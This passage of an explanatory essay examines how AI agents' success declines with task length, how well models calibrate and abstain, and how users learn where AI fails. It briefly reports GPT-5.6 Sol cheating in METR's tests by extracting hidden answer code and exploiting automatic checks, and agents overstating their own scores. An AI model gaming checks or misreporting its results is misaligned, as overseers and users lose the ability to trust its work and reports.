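In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard rate as the simplest process that would produce METR's curves. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of a task is the same however far it has come. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The arithmetic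 is the same as for compounding errors, but with task length measured in minutes of human time instead of steps.

Under a constant hazard, a model whose 50% horizon is h has a 0.5^(t/h) chance of succeeding at a task of length t. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times h (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

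Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, fits much less well. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post that reproduces METR's announcement, gives an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. The model could do half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours, but was no better than earlier models at reaching an 80% success rate. Its 80% horizon was slightly below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

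Gus Hamilton (2026) tested whether METR's individual results fit a constant hazard, in which an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail at every point in a task. He asked whether AI agents instead become less likely to fail as they go on, by analogy with cancer. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because its body corrects errors better. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter, k. The chance of success is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during a task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1.

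For every model, k was below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong. He estimates k at about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares these curves with METR's measurements, ordered from most abrupt to most gradual.

| | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
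|---|---|
| A perfect cliff | 1 |
| Constant hazard | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 min and 59 min) | 0.25 |
| Declining hazard, k = 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27 min and 4 h 49 min) | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimate (1 h 3 min and 14 h 30 min) | 0.07 |
| Declining hazard, k = 0.37, as for people | 0.05 |

The position of Opus 4.5 suggests a k of around 0.48, closer to the value for people than to that for other models. But when Hamilton fitted the model's own results, its k was similar to that of other AI agents. This puzzled Ord, who had expected a more human value because it would have explained the wide gap between the two horizons. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to tell.

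Time horizon estimates are even noisier for newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few for judging models that complete many of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This figure is lower than the one in the table, probably because of a correction that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

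METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. They detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks could eventually show how steeply the strongest models' performance declines. For now, the evidence for a gradual decline is good for models up to late 2025 but thin for later ones.

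### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton reads a declining hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems during a task. An agent that gets through the early part has probably understood the task and can correct its own mistakes. People seem to do this better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the 12-hour figure would have been only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, while his own rule squares it.) Ord also notes that the human figures combine people of different ability, which by itself would make the decline look more gradual.

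Mixing tasks can produce the same effect. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and has a constant hazard on each task. Its half-life is ten hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Its average success falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 97 minutes. The ratio is 0.21, which is roughly the fivefold gap METR originally reported. The hazard appears to fall because the agent completes hardly any of the hard tasks at longer lengths, so its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones.

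METR's figures for GPT-5 are strong evidence that its average success rate mixes tasks of very different difficulty for the model, even when the tasks are of similar length. The model's 50% horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its hazard had been constant and equal for all tasks, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on at most about 7% of them.

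This doesn't rule out recovery, and both may be happening. METR's horizon data record whether an agent finished a task, not when it went wrong, so neither Ord nor Hamilton could see whether the hazard changed during a run. Hamilton adds that length and difficulty are too closely tied in these tasks for him to separate them.

The shape of the curve also depends on the human times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as the human time grows. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly change its 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is near the top of the range.

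In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthened every task's time by the same factor would not change the ratio between two horizons. Errors that differ from task to task would make that ratio smaller, because they place some hard tasks among the easy ones and vice versa, which flattens the curve.

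### A gradual average can hide many cliffs

Suppose a model does ten kinds of work, and in each it always succeeds on tasks up to a certain length and always fails on longer ones. The limit is 5 minutes for the first kind, 10 minutes for the second, and so on, doubling up to about 43 hours. Averaged over all ten, its success rate falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length, which looks like an almost ideal case of graceful degradation. Yet a person who used it for only one kind of work would see it fail abruptly. GPT-5's results near its horizon, where it either always succeeded or always failed on two thirds of the tasks, are closer to this pattern than to a gradual decline on each task.

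OpenAI's figures on its own agents' research work show the same contrast. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, doubling the length would have reduced success to 21%. But success also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who switches from asking an agent to monitor a training run to asking it to launch one may therefore see a much steeper drop than one who doubles the length of a task. Some of that drop could reflect length, if launching a run usually takes longer than monitoring one.

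This shows that a smooth curve against time is poor evidence that a particular user will get a smooth decline. It doesn't prove that failure is sudden, because the result for each kind of work is itself an average. The METR update found a similar gap between kinds of work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although the models had continued to improve at coding.

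A gradual average decline is also less reassuring when a job requires high reliability. In OpenAI's figures, the odds of success fall by about 37% each time task length doubles. If that slope held for shorter tasks, agents would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the real-world horizon at 80% success is far shorter than METR's chart suggests and has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on it. He makes a fair point about the horizon's length, but METR measures its horizons on well-specified tasks and has never claimed that they carry over to ordinary work.

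Nobody knows the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, even for the kind of work METR tests. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the available results about equally well, each doing better for seven of the language models Hamilton compared. But Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's does. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

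### Retries, tools and fresh starts

Retrying fixes occasional failures but does very little for questions that are consistently beyond a model. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, measured how often a small Qwen model got a question right on one attempt and how often it got at least one of eight attempts right. Success rose from 10.6% to 51.5% on long sums and from 67.8% to 93.3% on school maths problems. If the model's chance of success had been 67.8% on every attempt at every maths problem, eight attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. Instead, it got about 7% of them wrong all eight times.

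They also change the shape of the boundary. The next table assumes an agent with a constant hazard that can make eight independent attempts, and a perfect check that picks out a successful one.

| Length of task, in half-lives | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3% |

Retries raise the agent's 80% horizon from 0.32 half-lives to 2.46, so it can handle tasks almost eight times as long. They also raise the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon from 0.32 to 0.68, so its performance falls off more abruptly beyond that point. Real agents would gain less. GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its horizon, so unlimited retries and a perfect check could raise its success there from about half to about two thirds.

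A tool can eliminate a sudden drop in accuracy if it takes over the steps where errors accumulate. A short program can correctly print all 32,767 moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, and Rameshkumar and colleagues point out that models can write such programs for puzzles like Apple's. Success then no longer depends on the number of disks. But as with rare ciphers, writing code helps mainly with problems that someone can state exactly. Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote their proof puzzles in sentences partly because a program can't solve those so easily.

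Splitting a long job into short ones is another common approach, and its value depends on why the hazard declines. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a k of 0.6, and eight fresh agents each take a half-hour piece of a four-hour job. If the hazard falls during a run, every fresh agent starts at the high initial failure rate, a drawback that the forum post *On economics of A(S)I agents* also considers. Each piece then succeeds 82% of the time, but all eight succeed only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent doing the whole job. If the decline comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the hazard within this job is constant and splitting it makes no difference. Running the same jobs whole and in pieces would help decide between the two explanations.

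If each half-hour piece is checked and an agent that fails gets one more attempt, each piece succeeds 97% of the time and the whole job 77% of the time, even if the hazard falls during a run. But a person or program has to notice the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed METR's automatic checks by exploiting them, and in work without such a check, there is no way to choose among the answers from eight attempts.

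## Can a general-purpose model tell when it is past its boundary?

MYCIN could print "unrecognized response" because it had a list of bacteria to check against. A general-purpose model has no list of the requests it can handle, and it often answers requests it can't handle as fluently as easy ones. To warn a user, it would have to estimate its own chance of being right. It could then state that estimate as a confidence level, or decline to answer when the estimate is low. Either would also help a user choose among eight attempts at a task when nobody can check them.

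### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. To measure *calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

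*Discrimination* is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so it depends only on ranking. If ties count as half, assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Abstention* means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. To abstain well, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a rule for acting on that estimate.

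Suppose three assistants each get 60 out of 100 questions right. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a case handed back scores 0, so users should accept only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right.

| | Constant confidence | Random confidence | Overconfident but well sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 100 answers | 90% on 50 answers, 30% on the other 50 | 99% on 60 answers, 85% on the other 40 |
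| Right answers in each group | 60 | 30 and 30 | 57 and 3 |
| Average stated confidence | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Points if users believe the stated confidence | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Points once users know the track record | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The constant and random assistants have an average confidence that matches their accuracy, but neither helps anyone find the 40 errors. The well-sorted assistant does the most harm to people who believe its numbers. But once somebody has checked enough answers to notice that those marked 85% are almost certainly wrong, it is the only one of the three worth using. Anyone with a record of graded answers can repair calibration by relabelling the numbers, but relabelling can't create discrimination because it treats all answers with the same number alike.

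### Why training may reward guessing

Before developers adapt a pretrained model for conversation, its probabilities are often well calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors explain that training tends to correct a model that systematically gives some statements too much probability, because scaling those probabilities down would improve its training score. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning, and note that later training can disturb it.

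A well-calibrated model still makes mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only remember them. Kalai and his co-authors show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

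Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage this. When a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and "I don't know" always scores 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than not answering.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions out of 100. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. On a test that gives 1 point for each correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, the first model scores 60 and the second 70. If each mistake loses 1 point, the second model's score drops to 40, and if each loses 3, it drops to −20. The first model's score stays at 60 in both cases.

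Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. They don't think another specialised test for invented facts would help much, because a cautious model would still lose points on all the others. They want the main tests to use the stated threshold and penalty formula described earlier. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) One model could be best at every threshold if each test states its threshold. Otherwise, the right amount of caution depends on a penalty missing from the instructions.

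The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that a model tuned to maximise such scores should guess. The paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring.

### Questions that have no answer

Any definite answer to an unanswerable question is a mistake, so these questions directly test whether a model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and counted a response as abstention if the model declined to answer, expressed uncertainty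 or pointed out what was missing.

Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost absent on a set of medical cases. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This fits the guessing argument better than the idea that models will become more cautious as they become more capable.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the ordinary models they were trained from, with an average drop of 24%. Giving the reasoning models more room to think generally made their answers more accurate but did not make them abstain more, and sometimes they abstained less. The result for OpenAI's o1 was mixed.

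The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing details. Abstention then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their working than in their final answers, which were still definite. Their failure to abstain was therefore partly a failure to report that doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

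When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without declining many more answerable questions. The researchers doubt that instructions can solve the problem, because they think models lack the ability to reason about uncertainty, but this result suggests that the models' default behaviour is also part of the problem. The measurements are imperfect, since another language model decided what counted as abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

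A later test suggests that newer models still have this problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed and let them abstain. GPT-4o abstained most often, 38.2% of the time. GPT-5, released more than a year later, chose a wrong option 80.8% of the time. Exam questions normally have a right option, so a model may be more inclined to pick one here than when a patient describes symptoms. Even so, a doctor could not safely rely on a model to object when the options are wrong.

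### Stating the penalty

Current models don't reliably follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 small open models, from four model families at three training stages each. At a threshold of 75%, they declined an average of 20% of the questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

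The models were responding to the wording rather than being cautious. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, a higher threshold also made the models abstain less. One model treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

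Moon also tested whether the models could apply the rule when they didn't have to estimate anything. Each prompt contained a candidate answer, its probability of being right, and the threshold, and the models had to decide whether to submit the answer. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth submitting at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, so better estimates alone would not have helped them.

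Larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon reports that in a later study by Kalai's group, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

These results don't show that the scoring proposal would fail, because none of the models had been trained under it. Moon did train one small model on stated thresholds. After training at two thresholds, the model did not follow new ones consistently. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but did not match the rule closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance.

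### Newer models are better calibrated

Calibration has improved a good deal in the past two years. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports results for a range of models and one human tester. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The fourth column in the table below gives the score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

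| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |

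Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse with its own confidence levels than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence. Opus 4.6 scored much better than it would have with constant confidence. That requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so its discrimination was useful as well as its calibration. The human tester gained slightly more from varying their confidence than Opus 4.6 did, but one person answering 200 questions is weak evidence for comparing models with people.

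Results for agents are more mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

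Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks, and Claude models did best. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it barely changed and got worse in some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed without getting better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

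Whether discrimination is improving is separate from how good it is. On GAIA, where it stopped improving, most models would still have become somewhat more accurate by declining the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, where it improved, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which tasks to decline. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to do this. All the agents were overconfident, though newer Claude models were somewhat less so. With 26 tasks, the differences between models are uncertain.

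Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and another team found errors in 24 of them. An agent that solves such a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident because the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved more than any other property they measured.

### Can agents predict their own success?

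Before delegating an hour's work to an agent, a person wants to know whether it will succeed at that particular task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts for 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent did the task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The forecaster could read the code but not run it.

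| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after seeing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after seeing the finished work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The forecasters ranked tasks slightly better before the work began than after seeing the result. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the forecaster more confident and draws its attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, a forecaster gave 45% because it was unsure of a technical name the solution needed. After seeing a tidy solution, a forecaster gave 82%, and the solution failed. The pattern appeared in all three models, but with 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically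 significant.

Opus 4.5 became more pessimistic as it worked. Its average forecast of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a task, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, then 61% once the work was finished. The fall was at least as large on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more pessimistic as it learns more, because it would already have lowered its forecast. The falling forecasts were therefore poor grounds for stopping a run early.

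Asking the forecaster to look for bugs before giving a number reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5, but raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents. In one example, a solution that turned out to be wrong added a field to a library catalogue's search. The forecaster gave it an 85% chance of being right when not asked to look for bugs. When asked, it found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave 25%.

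For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search for bugs lowered the forecasts by about the same amount whether the solution worked or not. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated this model better by rescaling its original forecasts with a formula, which cut the calibration error to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so discrimination stayed at 0.58, close to that of the assistant with constant confidence. A user could trust the average forecast and still have little idea which tasks had failed. For Gemini and Opus, the search for bugs lowered forecasts more on failed tasks, so it may have added real information, but the difference could also be due to chance.

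A second model's prediction is not necessarily independent of the first's. For 87% of tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Results are somewhat better on short tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance. This ranking ability tended to improve only among Claude models, most of which had started behind several GPT and Llama models.

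More recent agents err in different directions. *AgentTime* (2026) compares coding agents' estimates of their ProgramBench scores with their real scores, which are determined by hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates were barely related to their real scores. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The older two models estimated their scores in the same turn as they did the work, and the newer two did so in a separate turn, so the two pairs are not strictly comparable.

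Underestimating usually does less harm than overestimating. Under the payoffs used earlier, a user who rejects a right answer forgoes 1 point, while a user who accepts a wrong one loses 4. At an 80% threshold, a user given an estimate of 86% would still have accepted Opus 5's two nearly perfect runs.

An agent may also recognise a hard task without noticing that it has made a mistake. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the confidence of two small Qwen agents on simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, discrimination between different tasks was about 0.83 for both agents, but discrimination between successful and failed attempts at the same task was 0.61 for one and 0.46 for the other. Over whole runs, the number of steps taken so far separated successful attempts from failed ones better than either agent's confidence did.

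Discrimination between tasks matters more for locating a boundary, because the boundary depends on the chance of success at a kind of task, not on how one attempt turns out. These agents therefore had some useful information about where their boundary was, although they would have been poor at catching their own slips.

### Which signals reach ordinary users

Rabanser and colleagues relied on agents' ratings of their own work because, they argue, people who use leading models through standard interfaces have no other practical measure of confidence. Those interfaces generally don't show the model's internal states or the probabilities behind its words. A developer could use both and also train a separate program to predict failures. Doubts in a model's written reasoning are easier to read, but many products hide or summarise that reasoning.

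Even the self-rating usually appears only if somebody asks for it. The icing aid in the earlier simulator study displayed its confidence throughout the flight, but a chatbot asked about a drug dose normally answers without a confidence rating. Users can ask for a rating or tell the model when not to answer, but they have to suspect a problem first. The company that builds a product on a model can put such an instruction in the system prompt for all users.

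Users can also repeat the question. Anyone who asked for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates would have known that at least two were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeed and fail at the same task on different runs, so repetition reveals more than it would with a perfectly consistent system. It can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, though, and repeating an hour-long task is slow and can cause problems if the agent sends emails or moves money along the way.

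A company with thousands of graded answers could go further and rescale the model's confidence before showing it, or withhold answers below a threshold. Moon tested a version of this. A threshold tuned on the same kinds of question it would later filter clearly beat the instruction to answer or abstain at a 50% threshold. A threshold tuned on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another did worse than the same instruction at a 75% threshold. Such a filter has its own boundary, and users would get no more warning of it than of the model's.

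## Can users tell where the boundary lies?

Even if a system gives no reliable warning, its boundary can be visible to users who have learned where it fails. People learn this about old cars and colleagues. Whether they can learn it about an AI system depends on what its mistakes have in common and what people conclude from the answers they have seen.

### Learning when Marvin is wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what makes an AI's mistakes learnable. An AI's "error boundary" is a description of the cases it gets wrong, and the boundary is *parsimonious* if a short rule covers them. Suppose a hospital's AI predicts which patients will be readmitted. "It is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure" is a short rule, and adding younger patients with low blood pressure makes it longer. The boundary is *stochastic* if the rule holds only some of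 the time, for example if the AI is wrong about 90% of those older patients and right about the rest.

Errors can look random to a user even when they aren't. If an AI's mistakes depend on a laboratory result that a doctor's screen doesn't show, the doctor sees the AI get some patients right and other, similar patients wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tested both properties with an online game. Paid workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict on whether it was defective or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The ratio of loss to gain is the same as in the earlier examples, so accepting a verdict made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.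 The game chose the definition of a defect at random, so workers had no relevant expertise and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

On average, workers did learn, and their earnings moved closer to the best possible as the game went on, but learning could be slow. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue ones and learned about those, then made the mistake on a red one again. The worker took about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike, even though the rule had only two conditions, objects had only three visible features, and the game showed the result of every decision immediately.

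Workers earned less when Marvin's mistakes followed two such rules instead of one, and less again when the objects had more features. The share of workers making the best choice still rose towards 100% when Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, as long as it was never wrong about the others. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, that share stayed near 50%.

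The payoffs may partly explain the last result. With 15% errors outside the rule, accepting Marvin there earned an average of 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin was never wrong there. A worker who pressed the button every time gave up very little, so workers had less reason to learn the boundary, which was also harder to learn. The researchers dropped the lowest-earning quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have excluded some who tried and failed, so the game probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

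General-purpose models do well on some of these properties and poorly on others. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so many of its failures are consistent. That helps users only if they can see what the failing tasks have in common. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers followed a rule about as short as Marvin's, but few users would have guessed it. Users also have to check answers to notice failures, and someone who relies on a model's summary of a contract may not learn for months that it left out a clause.

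### Telling people the rule

If users are slow to learn from experience where an AI fails, someone who already knows the pattern could describe it to them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this in three experiments by showing people details of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases, such as a common type of failure. These descriptions could improve the joint performance of person and AI, but the benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong. For example, someone who speaks no Japanese gains little from hearing that a translation tool mishandles Japanese idioms, because they would need a translator to correct the errors.

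The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

Explaining how a system works is different from describing where it fails, and can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Participants who received a description of the assistant's structure understood it better and found it more usable than those who received other descriptions, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. Knowing how a system works could plausibly make people feel competent with it without telling them which sentences to check.

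Someone also has to find the pattern of failures before they can describe it. That is feasible for a tool with one job. For a model that accepts almost any request, nobody has a full list of weak spots, and such a list would be too long to read.

### From one answer to the next

Most users have no list of what a system can do, so they try a few questions and extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this extrapolation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

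Their argument compares two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The second model can answer every question the first can and more, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, with the payoffs used earlier. The arithmetic model, used only for arithmetic, earns 100 points. The stronger model, used for everything, gets 200 right and 100 wrong, for a net loss of 200 points.

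Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen to nearly any such pair. Whenever one model answers everything that another does, some way of choosing questions makes the weaker model perform better. The proof excludes models that are always right or always wrong. It shows only that the reversal is possible, so the researchers collected data on how people actually choose questions.

Their survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature along with puzzles designed to be hard for language models. A participant first estimated how likely a language model, which the survey did not name, was to answer one question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments.

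For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A model's answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave them no reason to think differently about its arithmetic. Over seven rounds, the researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so the data are better evidence of how people extrapolate than of how often they do.

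People's extrapolations followed patterns. Trained on the survey, BERT, a small and fairly old language model, predicted which pairs of questions would change someone's estimate with a discrimination of 0.81, compared with 0.60 when using only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer is more likely to change people's minds than a right one (46% versus 32%). People who see a model fail an easy question expect less of it on hard ones, but seeing it succeed on an easy question raises their expectations only a little.

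In three cases, people who saw Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, answer one question correctly raised their estimate that it would answer a second one correctly. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it misled them about the model. In the first case, Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at plain arithmetic. In the second, it kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In the third, it correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on, but couldn't pick out which of two acts was clearly wrong.

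### Did stronger models mislead people more?

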